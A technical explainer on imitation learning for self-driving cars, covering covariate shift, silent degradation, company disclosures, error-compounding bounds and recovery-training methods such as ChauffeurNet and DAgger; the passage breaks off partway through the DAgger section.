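# Imitation learning from fleet driving data: covariate shift and silent degradation outside the training distribution

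## How a car learns to drive from fleet logs

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from recordings of an expert instead of from hand-written rules. For cars, the experts are ordinary drivers. Modern vehicles can record camera and other sensor data along with the driver's steering and pedal inputs, and a manufacturer with many such vehicles on the road accumulates a very large *fleet log* of these recordings. A neural network trained on that log, called the *policy*, turns sensor input into a planned path or into steering and speed commands.

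Such a policy often drives well in the kind of traffic that makes up most of its logs. It can fail in rare or new situations, even while every indicator in the car looks normal. The training procedure largely explains both.

Imitation learning was used for driving before there were fleets to collect data, as in ALVINN, a road-following system from 1989. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) describes its three-layer network, which took a camera image of 30 by 32 units and a laser range image of 8 by 32 as input and produced a steering direction and sharpness as output. Its developers had already noticed that human drivers hardly ever stray from the road, so the network got few examples of how to return to it.

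### From one recorded frame to the loss

In one logged moment, a car rounds a gentle left-hand bend, the front camera records a frame, and the driver holds the steering at 4 degrees left. The frame is the input $s$ and the 4 degrees are the action $a$. In practice, the input also includes other cameras, a few seconds of history, the speed and the route. Training software splits the whole drive, a sequence $(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$, into separate such pairs and shuffles them among millions of others.

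The frame passes through the network, whose weights $\theta$ start out random, and the network outputs, say, 1 degree left. Under squared error, a common choice for continuous actions, the loss is $(4-1)^2 = 9$. The software then computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The next time a similar frame comes up, the output may be 1.3 degrees. The network's output has no effect on the car in the log, which follows the bend as the human steered it.

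*Behaviour cloning* is this procedure repeated over the whole log. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, writes the objective as an expected loss, which training approximates by an average over the recorded pairs:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim p_E}\big[\ell(a, f(s,\theta))\big] \;\approx\; \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell(a_j, f(s_j,\theta))$$

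Here $f(s,\theta)$ is the policy's output, $\ell$ is the loss on one pair, $M$ is the number of pairs, and $p_E$ is the distribution of inputs and actions produced when the expert drives. For steering, $\ell = \lVert a - f(s,\theta)\rVert^2$. If the policy outputs a path, $a$ is a list of points, and the loss is the sum of the squared distances between those points and the policy's. If the policy chooses among manoeuvres, such as keeping the lane or moving left, the loss is $-\ln \pi(a \mid s,\theta)$, where $\pi(a \mid s,\theta)$ is the probability the policy gives to the human's choice. The loss is about 0.22 when that probability is 0.8 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

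The loss is an average over $p_E$, so each situation counts in proportion to how often human drivers encountered it. Suppose the squared error is 1 on ordinary frames, but on one frame in a million the output is wrong by 30 degrees, a squared error of 900. The mean loss rises from 1 to about 1.0009, which is too small a change to notice on a training curve.

The loss also measures how far the policy's output is from the recorded action, not how dangerous that output is. If half the drivers in the log steered 10 degrees left around an obstacle in mid-lane and half steered 10 degrees right, the output with the lowest squared error is zero degrees, which sends the car straight at the obstacle. Designers can avoid this problem by having the network output several candidate paths with probabilities, but a small loss still shows only that the policy resembles the drivers on inputs recorded while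 they were driving.

In the example, the gradient ran from the steering error back through every layer to the pixels. A system trained this way, as one piece and without hand-written interfaces between perception and planning, is *end to end*. A *modular* system has separate components that detect objects, predict where they will go, plan and control, each passing a defined output to the next. Modular systems let engineers trace a fault to a component, as Kapse notes, but a misread traffic light then leads to a wrong plan. The interfaces also discard information, since a detector that outputs only a box and a class label drops the rest of the scene. An end-to-end network can keep that context, but it needs large and varied data, and its bad decisions are hard to trace to a cause. In practice, the two designs overlap. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues,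 2026) describes "modular end-to-end" systems, which keep perception and prediction as visible intermediate stages but train them under one shared objective.

### What the logs contain and what they leave out

Fleet logs are attractive because they are so large. Tesla's *The Future of Transport* puts the company's fleet at over six million vehicles and gives two figures for the training data of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the driver-assistance system it sells: "billions of miles" of driving, and what amounts to over 100 years of driving scenarios. These figures do not match, since a hundred years of continuous driving at 30 miles an hour is about 26 million miles. The miles may describe the whole pool of data and the years a selection from it, though Tesla does not explain. Heavy selection would fit *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, captaincaptain's unofficial notes on a 2025 conference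 talk by Ashok Elluswamy, who heads Tesla's AI work. According to these notes, the fleet can supply 500 years of driving data a day, most of it "boring", and automatic triggers pick out what is worth collecting. The notes are a weak source, but if they are roughly right, a fleet's raw mileage is a poor guide to what its policy trained on.

The logs also record real traffic, including interactions and local driving habits that a simulator has to approximate. Xu and colleagues point out that human annotation of objects and trajectories is expensive and scales badly. Behaviour cloning doesn't need this annotation because the driver's own action serves as the label. Companies can collect these labelled examples even while the new policy has no control of the car, by running it in "shadow mode" and comparing its output with the driver's actions.

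Fleet logs contain few failures because competent drivers seldom crash. They also contain few recoveries for a policy to copy, because these drivers seldom drift half out of their lane. Rare and dangerous situations (the *long tail*) are individually uncommon but together matter for safety, and they appear in the logs only as often as they happen on the road.

Logs also omit the driver's reasons. A log shows that a driver braked at a certain moment, but not whether she braked because a ball rolled out from behind a van, because the car ahead slowed, or because she was looking for a parking space. A policy can lower its loss just as much by relying on any cue that reliably accompanies the braking as by relying on the true cause. A policy that relies on such a cue instead of the cause has learned a *shortcut*.

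Behaviour cloning assumes that the expert acts well, but according to Santana, real demonstrators overshoot turns, hesitate and react late. A model that copied them perfectly would reproduce these faults.

### Covariate shift, self-induced and external

Because the objective averages over the drivers' inputs, it gives no direct assurance about other inputs. The statistical name for the problem is *covariate shift*. Write $p_{\text{train}}(s)$ for how often an input occurs in the logs, $p_{\text{use}}(s)$ for how often it occurs once the policy is in use, and $a^*$ for the right action. Covariate shift means that

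$$p_{\text{use}}(s) \neq p_{\text{train}}(s) \quad\text{while}\quad p_{\text{use}}(a^* \mid s) = p_{\text{train}}(a^* \mid s).$$

The mix of inputs changes, and the right response to each input stays as it was.

How often an input occurs depends on who is driving and on the world they drive in. Let $d(\pi, W)$ be the distribution of inputs when policy $\pi$ drives in world $W$. The logs come from $d(\pi_E, W)$, where $\pi_E$ is the human expert and $W$ is the world when the logs were recorded. When the trained policy $\pi_\theta$ drives instead, the distribution becomes $d(\pi_\theta, W)$. This change is *self-induced shift*, since only the driver differs. If the world also changes to $W'$, the car faces $d(\pi_\theta, W')$, and the change from $W$ to $W'$ is *external shift*.

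A self-induced shift can happen with nothing unusual on the road, even on a dry afternoon on a route that appears in the logs thousands of times. If the policy steers slightly too little in a bend, the car might end up 60 centimetres right of where any human driver would be. The camera then shows the kerb from an angle that rarely appears in training, so the next output is less reliable, and errors can grow from step to step. Santana uses "covariate shift" for this mismatch between the learner's trajectories and the expert's, and traces it to several ordinary causes, including limited network capacity, finite data, sensor noise and control delays.

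Fog is an external shift. Foggy frames are rare in the logs but make up the whole of a drive in fog. The right response to a foggy frame, which is to slow down, has not changed. A policy that had copied its drivers flawlessly on every logged input could still fail in fog, though it would not drift in the bend. The two shifts also reinforce each other, since worse steering in fog puts the car in unusual positions in fog.

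Covariate shift assumes that the right action for a given input stays the same, and some rare situations break that assumption. Suppose a policy is trained in cities that allow a right turn at a red light after a stop, and the car then enters a city that forbids it. The camera frame at the junction can be identical while the right action has changed, so this is not covariate shift. A policy that receives only the frame cannot be right in both cities, so it needs another input, such as the location. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a case that is harder to classify, in which a vehicle is on fire ahead, the lane beside it is clear, and the car should choose another route or turn around. The flames are in the image, so a good enough policy could tell this street from an ordinary one. But if a network processes the fire as only a small patch of unfamiliar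 pixels, the two inputs are nearly alike to it, and the logged action is to drive past.

Whether more data helps depends on this distinction. More logs from foggy days improve driving in fog, but more logs from cities that allow the turn make the policy assign a higher probability to the wrong action in the city that forbids it.

### When degradation is silent

A driving policy that gets worse outside its training data is a bigger problem when no one finds out in time, and the term *silent degradation* is useful only if it is reserved for that case. It applies when a system performs well on familiar driving but worse on some unfamiliar driving, and no confidence value, monitor or warning reveals the drop early enough for the car or a person to act.

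When a self-driving car enters a fog bank at 72 km/h (20 metres a second), its system may slow down, warn the driver that visibility is too poor, and hand over control with time to spare. The service has degraded, since the car no longer drives itself, but the degradation is not silent because the system warned the driver.

Another car fails to slow for a stationary lorry and sounds an alarm half a second before impact. It covers 10 metres in that time but needs about 25 metres to stop, even under hard braking at 8 m/s² and before any allowance for human reaction time. The warning came too late for the car to stop, so the failure counts as silent, but anyone who counts logged warnings without checking their lead time will misclassify it.

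The remaining car drives on at its usual speed with a high and steady confidence value. This is consistent with silent degradation but doesn't establish it. If the car still detects and avoids obstacles as well as it does on a clear day (with the help of radar, say), it has generalised to fog and was right to give no alarm. It shows silent degradation only if its driving has become worse, for instance because it now reacts too late to stopped vehicles. Establishing that requires measuring collisions, near misses or necessary interventions per mile driven in fog. US regulators have also investigated how Tesla's system performs in poor visibility.

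Fleet-wide averages are a poor measure of how a driving model performs outside its training distribution, because familiar driving dominates them. In *Article 39*, a dashboard of safety evidence for European approval of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla reports collision rates by road class that are well below those of manually driven Teslas, but says it cannot currently break down its fleet-wide telemetry directly by weather, lighting or traffic density. Separate fixed-route tests in six European cities do record weather and time of day, and they found no safety-critical events in more than 230,000 scenario tests. Because these are structured tests on chosen routes, they provide more evidence about the listed conditions than about unexpected ones.

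The same document describes a driver monitoring system that issues escalating warnings to an inattentive driver. These warnings would not count as a signal in the sense used here because they depend on the driver's attention, and an attentive driver can receive none while the policy is failing.

### What Tesla, Wayve and Waymo disclose

Among cars on the road, Tesla's come closest to the textbook picture of imitation learning, by the company's own description. Tesla writes in the European document that the network at the core of its system learns behaviours that "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports an October 2025 post in which Elluswamy explained that the system is trained end to end, with gradients running from the controls back to the sensor inputs, and that it learns value judgements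 from human data.

Imitation is only part of the training. The release notes for version 14.3, reproduced in TeslaMagz's *V14.3 (2026.2.9.6) Software Update*, list an upgraded stage of reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from rewards for good outcomes instead of by matching recorded actions. They also list added rewards for proactive safety around small animals, and hard examples from the fleet for traffic lights. The notes for version 14.3.7, in Tessie's *Version 2026.21.5* (2026), still list that stage in August 2026. Tesla's *AI & Robotics* describes a full build of 48 separate networks, which is hard to reconcile with a single end-to-end network and may be out of date.

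Wayve, a London company that licenses driving software to car makers, describes itself in similar terms but in less detail. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, told Microsoft that it is building "a data-driven stack with end-to-end deep learning". In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, he described one large network from sensor input to motion, but said this was "at a very simple level" and that the architecture also has to serve functional safety. The February 2026 funding announcement, published by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor, adds that the model was trained on data from over 70 countries and drove in more than 500 cities without city-specific tuning. This claim is relevant to external shift, but it would be stronger with a failure rate.

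Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, says its system is not purely end-to-end. According to its 2025 account, gradients flow through the whole model during training, as in an end-to-end system, but the model also outputs explicit objects and road elements, and a separate onboard layer checks each planned trajectory. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls that independent layer non-negotiable and warns of "black box failures" in systems that go straight from pixels to steering. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) rightly reported the argument in August as a criticism of competitors. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* draws the opposite lesson from the 2025 account and stresses that both companies now train end to end. Both readings can be right, because a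 network can be trained end to end and still have its output checked before the car acts on it.

Waymo has moved further from imitating human logs than the other two say they have. The company writes that it used to rely heavily on manual driving data, and that its autonomous mileage now far exceeds that data. It uses automated evaluation to flag poor driving in the autonomous logs, generates better alternatives as training examples, and trains the policy further with reinforcement learning in simulation. The autonomous logs contain the policy's own mistakes, which logs of human driving cannot.

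No company states in these accounts how much of the final behaviour comes from imitation and how much from reinforcement learning, which logs survive selection, or how performance changes in conditions missing from the training data. Tesla and Wayve also don't describe a runtime check comparable to Waymo's, though they may have one. An outsider can therefore learn very little about a particular car from the label "end to end". The theory of behaviour cloning applies most directly to one stage of the car's training, and an outsider has to judge from how the car drives whether later stages have fixed the weaknesses of that stage.

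## Calculating how small errors grow when the car drives itself

The car's own errors can lead it into situations that are rare or missing in the logs, so a low error rate on the logs doesn't directly give the total error over a whole drive. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that this total can grow with the square of the drive's length. Later work found settings where the growth disappears and others where it is exponential.

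### Deriving the quadratic bound

A drive consists of $T$ decisions, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1, such as 0 for normal driving and 1 for a step spent off the road. $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost when the policy $\pi$ drives. For now, the policy picks from a short list of actions, such as left, straight and right, so it either matches the expert or makes an error. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability of an error at step $t$ on inputs from the expert's driving, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over the drive. Engineers can estimate $\varepsilon$ from logs they kept out of training.

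Until its first error, the policy does exactly what the expert would have done, so the car is where the expert's car would be. The probability that the first error comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that error the car may meet inputs unlike those in the logs, and training puts no limit on what the policy does there. The derivation assumes the worst, a cost of 1 at step $t$ and at every later step, which adds up to $T-t+1$. Summing over all possible times of the first error gives

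$$J(\pi_\theta)-J(\pi_E)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\;=\;T^2\varepsilon .$$

One factor of $T$ is the number of steps at which the first error can occur, and the other is the number of later steps at which it can lead to further errors. In an ordinary prediction task, a wrong answer doesn't affect the next input, so the expected number of errors is only $T\varepsilon$.

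Driving can also come close to $T\varepsilon$ if errors are easy to correct. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, define $u$ as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Suppose the policy drives the first $t$ steps and the expert drives the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes a single action by the policy, and if that action is wrong, it adds at most $u$. After $T$ such moves the policy drives the whole way, so

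$$J(\pi_\theta)\;\le\;J(\pi_E)+u\,T\,\varepsilon' .$$

If the expert could undo any error within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the cost grows in proportion to $T$. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the drive, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the cost again grows quadratically.

The two bounds use different error rates. $\varepsilon$ is measured on inputs the expert encountered, and $\varepsilon'$ on inputs that the policy's own driving leads to. Logs of human driving give only $\varepsilon$. A policy trained almost entirely on well-centred cars can have a tiny $\varepsilon$ and a large $\varepsilon'$, which is why methods such as DAgger collect the expert's actions on inputs from the policy's own driving.

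### One minute against ten minutes

Take a policy that makes 10 decisions a second, with an error probability of 0.0001 at each step while it is on course. That is one error in about 17 minutes of driving. In the worst case the car never recovers, so step $t$ is lost if any error has happened by then. The expected number of lost steps is

$$L(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\big]=T-\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^T\big)}{\varepsilon}.$$

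For one minute, or 600 steps, this comes to about 18 lost steps, and for ten minutes, or 6,000 steps, about 1,490. A drive ten times as long therefore loses about 84 times as many steps. The factor is less than 100 because a drive cannot lose more steps than it has, and after ten minutes about 45% of drives have already gone wrong. The bound $T^2\varepsilon$ gives 36 and 3,600, roughly double the exact values.

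Few errors on a real road are permanent. To see how much recovery matters, we can assume that an off-course car has a fixed probability of returning to its course at each step.

| Average time to recover | Steps lost in 1 minute | Steps lost in 10 minutes | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never recovers | 17.7 | 1,488 | 84 times |
| 100 seconds | 14.6 | 463 | 32 times |
| 2 seconds | 1.2 | 12 | 10 times |
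| One step | 0.06 | 0.6 | 10 times |

The cars in all four rows have the same error rate on the expert's inputs, so testing them against the logs would not reveal any difference. Over ten minutes, the worst car loses about 2,500 times as many steps as the best.

The table also helps with choosing $T$. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) recommends treating $T$ as an "effective time horizon", which is how long one mistake can propagate, rather than as the number of decisions in the drive. If the car recovers in 2 seconds, the effective horizon is about 20 steps. The car then loses about $20^2\times 0.0001=0.04$ steps in each stretch of that length. Ten minutes contain 300 such stretches, which gives the 12 lost steps in the table. A long motorway journey is therefore not a great problem in itself for a car that recovers quickly.

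### Why quadratic growth is not inevitable

If only $\varepsilon$ is known about a policy, no general bound can be better than quadratic growth. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts a sequence. In training, its input includes the previous correct output, but in use it gets its own previous output instead. Vodrahalli's *Imitation Learning* (2017) gives a toy version with two buttons, in which one wrong press makes a learned rule keep failing until another mistake happens to correct it. With the numbers above, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 1,250 mistakes in 6,000 steps, a little below 1,490 because a second mistake can cancel the first.

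These examples fix the error rate and then lengthen the task. A company, however, has a fixed set of logs, and the error rate depends on what the policy learns from them. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that behaviour cloning learns to act perfectly from a single expert demonstration in the driving-style example that Ross and Bagnell used to show quadratic growth. The example therefore shows how badly a policy with error rate $\varepsilon$ might perform, without showing that learning from data must produce such a policy.

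Foster, Block and Misra pressed this point in 2024. They proved that behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss can avoid any penalty for a longer horizon, a result that Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, accept for discrete actions and dispute for continuous ones. The logarithmic loss helps because of what it adds up to over a whole drive:

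$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\;=\;-\ln\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The product on the right is the probability that the policy reproduces all the expert's actions in that drive. A policy that gives each of those actions a probability of 0.9999 reproduces one minute of driving with probability 0.94 and ten minutes with probability 0.55. Minimising this loss therefore makes the policy match whole drives, and the number of independent drives determines how well it can match them.

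A simplified case is enough to show why $T$ drops out. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, training chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of deterministic policies, and one of them matches the expert exactly. Training then finds a policy that reproduces all $n$ logged drives. A policy that would deviate somewhere in a fraction $\rho$ of new drives has a chance of only $(1-\rho)^n\le e^{-\rho n}$ of reproducing all $n$ of the old ones. Adding up this chance over every policy in $\Pi$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen policy deviates in at most a fraction $\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$ of new drives. If one drive can cost at most $R$, then

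$$J(\pi_\theta)-J(\pi_E)\;\le\;R\,\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

If the cost is the number of steps spent off the road, then $R=T$ and the bound grows linearly with $T$. If the cost is a crash, which counts once and ends the drive, then $R=1$ and the bound does not depend on the length of the drive. This is consistent with $T^2\varepsilon$ because $\varepsilon$ does not stay constant as $T$ grows. Longer logged drives contain more decisions, and a policy that has reproduced all of them is likely to have a lower error rate per decision.

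The guarantee assumes that the same network acts at every step, since otherwise $\ln|\Pi|$ grows with $T$. It also assumes that some policy in the set matches the expert and that the drives are independent samples of the driving the car will face. Even then, the bound is loose for a large network. With 100 million weights of 16 bits each, $\ln|\Pi|$ is about 1.1 billion, so this simple count would require about 110 billion drives to limit deviations to 1% of new ones. Neural networks usually generalise far better than such counts suggest. The bound is therefore useful for showing how the cost changes with $T$ and $n$, but not for predicting a failure rate.

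### What no learner can avoid

Rajaraman and colleagues studied a world with $|\mathcal S|$ distinct situations and a learner with $N$ expert drives. They proved that for any learner, some such world makes the expected shortfall at least of order

$$\frac{|\mathcal S|\,T^2}{N}.$$

When the expert is deterministic, behaviour cloning achieves an expected loss of order $|\mathcal S|T^2/N$ for $N$ demonstration drives of $T$ steps each, and no method improves on this rate in the worst case. The learner fails in situations that its demonstrations never reached. The chance that a situation with probability $p$ is absent from $N$ drives but present in the next is $p(1-p)^N$, which never exceeds about $1/(eN)$, where $e$ is about 2.718. Summing over $|\mathcal S|$ situations gives an error rate of order $|\mathcal S|/N$ per step, which the quadratic bound multiplies by $T^2$. In this worst case,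 drives that last ten times as long need a hundred times as many demonstrations for the same expected loss.

This result agrees with the horizon-free one when both are applied to the same set of policies. Rajaraman and colleagues let the right action in a situation differ from step to step, so a learner has to find a separate rule for each step. The number of possible policies then grows with $T$ so that $\ln|\Pi|$ is proportional to $|\mathcal S|\,T$. With $R=T$, the horizon-free bound also becomes quadratic in $T$. Driving is closer to the favourable case in this respect, because a driving network uses the same weights at every step, and how to pass a parked van doesn't depend on whether the car is at decision 50 or 5,000.

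The worst case in the proof is also harsher than most roads because it includes a bad state that even the expert cannot leave, while human drivers can recover from most small drifts. Because of this state, the bound holds even for learners that can query the expert while driving.

Rajaraman and colleagues also found that a learner can do better if it knows how actions change the world, with a shortfall that grows at most like $T^{3/2}$ for a deterministic expert. A car maker knows fairly well how its vehicle responds to steering but much less about how a cyclist responds to the vehicle, so this improvement is easier to claim for lane keeping than for driving in traffic.

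### Steering is a continuous action

The analysis so far has assumed that the policy can match the expert exactly. But a steering angle is a real number, so if only exact matches count, a network that outputs 4.003 degrees where the driver held 4 has made an error. Simchowitz and colleagues give a simple proof that such errors are unavoidable. From $n$ noiseless samples of a function that changes gradually, a learner can approximate the function to within about $1/n$, but the probability that it hits the exact value at a new point is still zero. In the notation above, $\varepsilon=1$, so the bound $T^2\varepsilon$ only guarantees that the cost is below $T^2$, which was already obvious.

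Rounding steering angles to the nearest tenth of a degree makes exact matches possible again, but the rounding error remains. Simchowitz and colleagues show that errors of this size can also compound. For a continuous action, error growth depends on how the vehicle responds to a small deviation.

A car stays near the middle of its lane because the driver, or the policy, keeps steering it back. Suppose a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase is travelling at 20 metres a second with its front wheels pointing 0.1 degrees too far to the right. Without correction, it will be about 12 centimetres off its line after one second and more than a metre off after three.

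A one-line model shows what this feedback does. Let $x_t$ be the sideways offset and let each decision add an error of 1 millimetre:

$$x_{t+1}=\lambda x_t+1\text{ mm}.$$

The number $\lambda$ depends on both the vehicle and the policy. The following three cases have the same error per decision. If $\lambda=0.95$, each step removes 5% of the offset, and the offset never exceeds 2 centimetres. If $\lambda=1$, the offset reaches 60 centimetres after a minute. If the policy slightly overcorrects or steers the wrong way, so that $\lambda=1.05$, the offset passes 90 centimetres after about 8 seconds.

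Control engineers call a system stable when the effects of a disturbance die away. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong version, in which a difference in position or in action shrinks by a constant factor $\rho<1$ at each step, up to a fixed multiple $C$. If the vehicle under the *learned* policy has this property, the total cost of imitation is at most

$$\frac{C}{1-\rho}\,(2+L)$$

times the summed action error on the expert's inputs, where $L$ limits how sharply the policy's output changes with its input. With $C=1$, $\rho=0.95$ and $L=1$ the multiplier is 60, whether the drive lasts a minute or an hour.

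The logs, however, show only that the vehicle is stable under the expert. In their main theorem, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this is not enough to keep an imitator's errors small. They construct problems in which the vehicle is stable both on its own and under the expert, yet the driving error of any smooth, deterministic imitator can reach about $1.05^T$ times the achievable training error after $T$ decisions, up to a ceiling. At 10 decisions a second, that is a factor of 19 after 6 seconds and 131 after 10.

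The construction has two possible vehicles that look identical in the logs, because after any disturbance the expert never lets the car move in one direction. The learner therefore has to guess how to respond to an offset in that direction. In one version, each step multiplies the offset by $1.5+a$ in the first vehicle and by $-0.875+a$ in the second, where $a$ is the learner's guess. The offset dies away only if the multiplier is between $-1$ and $1$, a range of width 2. The two multipliers always differ by 2.375, so no guess works for both vehicles. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the expert, and copying the expert in the direction that does appear in the logs cancels the effect that kept the first vehicle stable on its own.

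Simchowitz and colleagues simulated this example. As they trained policies with squared error, the loss on held-out expert data fell, but the policies performed worse when they acted on their own. Over long runs, even random actions did better than the learned policies. They designed this artificial example to be hard, but it rules out the common assumption that a falling validation loss always means better driving.

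The theorem covers only policies that react to the current state alone and whose output varies smoothly, with at most a fixed amount of random noise. In the same simulation, a policy that committed to 4 or 8 actions at a time avoided exponential error growth, because the vehicle's own stability damped errors while those actions ran. A driving policy that outputs a path several seconds long gets this benefit only if the car follows part of the path before replanning and the vehicle is stable in the meantime. A car's lane position is not stable in this way. Many driving networks also take in a few seconds of history, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, but this doesn't prove that they are safe.

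If the vehicle is unstable without active control, the error can grow like $2^T$ for every learner that learns only from expert demonstrations, however complex its policy. A skidding car is closer to this case than a car on a dry, straight road.

Varied data can prevent the exponential growth. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary behaviour cloning has only a polynomial penalty when the expert keeps the vehicle stable and the expert's recorded states spread out smoothly in every direction. The logs then contain enough small offsets, and the expert's responses to them, to determine how the policy should steer back.

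### Which assumptions a fleet-trained car meets

A fleet-trained car meets some of the conditions for slow error growth. It uses one network throughout the drive, a crash ends the drive, and a human could correct most lane drifts within seconds. Ordinary drivers also wander a little within their lane, which gives the logs some of the spread that behaviour cloning needs. But that spread ends near the kerb, where correction matters most. In the last second before a collision, no driver could recover, so $u$ is large.

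Fleet data also fail other conditions that these formulas assume. Thousands of drivers don't act identically in the same situation, and a camera image leaves out part of what they knew. If automatic triggers select the interesting moments, as they reportedly do in Tesla's pipeline, the training data no longer follow the distribution of ordinary drives, and an error rate measured on them needs reweighting before it goes into any of the formulas. Engineers have to test stability under the learned policy with the policy in control.

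The worked example also assumed that errors are equally likely at every step, but real errors cluster in particular situations. Suppose a policy is wrong for 6 seconds at a certain type of roadworks, which appears in one of every hundred ten-minute drives, and is right everywhere else. Its average error rate is again 0.0001. But it errs in every drive that passes these roadworks and in no others, so only 1% of its drives contain an error, compared with 45% in the worked example. Anyone who receives a single error rate from a developer should therefore ask how the errors are distributed across situations.

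Inputs that are absent from the logs because the world has since changed are a separate problem, and none of these bounds covers it. Each one assumes that the car still drives in the world $W$ where the logs were recorded. An input that never occurs there has no effect on $\varepsilon$, whatever the policy would do with it. Some of the bounds allow for unfamiliar positions that result from the policy's own mistakes, by assuming the worst or by assuming stability. They make no allowance for a change of the world to $W'$. If a fraction $q$ of the moments in $W'$ is of a type missing from $W$, and the policy is as accurate as before on the rest, the error rate on an expert's drive through $W'$ can be as high as

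$$(1-q)\,\varepsilon+q .$$

For $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and $q=0.001$, this is 0.0011, eleven times the rate measured on the logs. More logs from $W$ can reduce $\varepsilon$ but don't change $q$.

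## Training the policy to recover from its own errors

Fleet logs contain few examples of cars returning to the lane, but engineers can add some. Each example pairs an input from an off-course car with the correct action, and methods differ in how they obtain the two.

| Method | Source of off-course inputs | Source of the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed logs | Logged paths that engineers shift sideways | A smooth curve back to the logged path |
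| DAgger | The policy's own driving | An expert, human or programmed |
| Training on rollouts | The policy's own driving inside a replayed log | The logged path |
| World model | A network's predictions of what follows the policy's actions | Closeness to situations from human driving |
| Reinforcement learning | The policy's own driving, usually in a simulator | A reward function |

All five are designed to address self-induced shift. Any improvement under external shift, such as fog or an unfamiliar obstacle, is a side effect that only some of the experiments measured.

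### Shifting the logged path

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a planner on about 26 million examples, or roughly 60 days of human driving. A separate perception system drew the road, the traffic lights and other road users as a top-down picture, and the network turned this picture, rather than camera images, into a path. In simulation, behaviour cloning was enough for stop signs, red lights and lane following. But when a parked car stood in the way, the policy got past it in 4 of 20 trials, hit it in 10 and got stuck behind it in 6. The policy also recovered in none of the 20 trials that started it off-centre before a bend.

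To create recovery examples, Bansal and colleagues took a logged path and kept its start and end. They moved the car's position in the middle by up to half a metre along each axis, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve through the three points. The second half of the curve is an example of steering back. On some of these curves, the car hits another vehicle or leaves the road. The researchers kept them because the real logs contained no collisions, and added loss terms that penalise the network when its predicted position overlaps another road user or the roadside. They gave perturbed examples a tenth of the weight of real ones so that the network would not learn to swerve.

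Perturbations alone raised the number of successful passes around the parked car from 4 to 11 and the number of recoveries from 0 to 10. Adding the new loss terms brought no further gain until the imitation loss was given less weight. The best version, which dropped that loss for a random half of the examples, passed the parked car 18 times and recovered all 20 times. But it slowed down correctly behind a slow car in only 17 of 20 trials, compared with 19 for perturbations alone.

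This method needs no expert and no simulator during training. It suited this network because a top-down picture is easy to redraw from a shifted position. An end-to-end policy needs the image that the camera would have recorded from, for example, half a metre to the right, and the log doesn't contain it. Engineers also choose the perturbations by hand, so the policy may train on errors that it seldom makes. Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026) add in *Rectify, Don't Regret* that a real car might not be able to reach some of the perturbed positions. Because the method moves only the car, the new examples contain no roads or objects that weren't already in the log.

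### Asking an expert about the policy's own mistakes

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, replaces invented errors with the policy's real ones. The procedure from Ross and colleagues runs as follows:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's driving.
2. Let this policy drive and record the inputs it encounters. In round $i$, the expert may make a random fraction $\beta_i$ of the decisions, so that a poor early policy doesn't wreck every drive.
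3. Ask the expert for the right action on each recorded input.
4. Add these pairs to all the earlier data.
5. Train the next policy on the whole collection.
6. Repeat from step 2 while $\beta_i$ shrinks towards zero, and keep the policy that does best in validation.

If the policy drifts 60 centimetres to the right in a bend, the frame from that position now enters the training data, along with the steering angle that would bring the car back. DAgger therefore trains the policy on inputs from its own driving, where $\varepsilon'$ in the error bound measures its errors. Ross and colleagues proved that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$, at least one of the policies does nearly as well on inputs from its own driving as the best available policy does on all the collected data. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), the guarantee also covers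 methods such as gradient descent that update the policy on each new batch instead of fully retraining it in each round.

Steps 2 and 3 are both difficult with a public fleet. Shadow mode doesn't help with step 2, because the inputs still come from a human's driving. Step 2 requires the policy to be in control, so an unfinished policy would drift towards kerbs and cyclists in real traffic.

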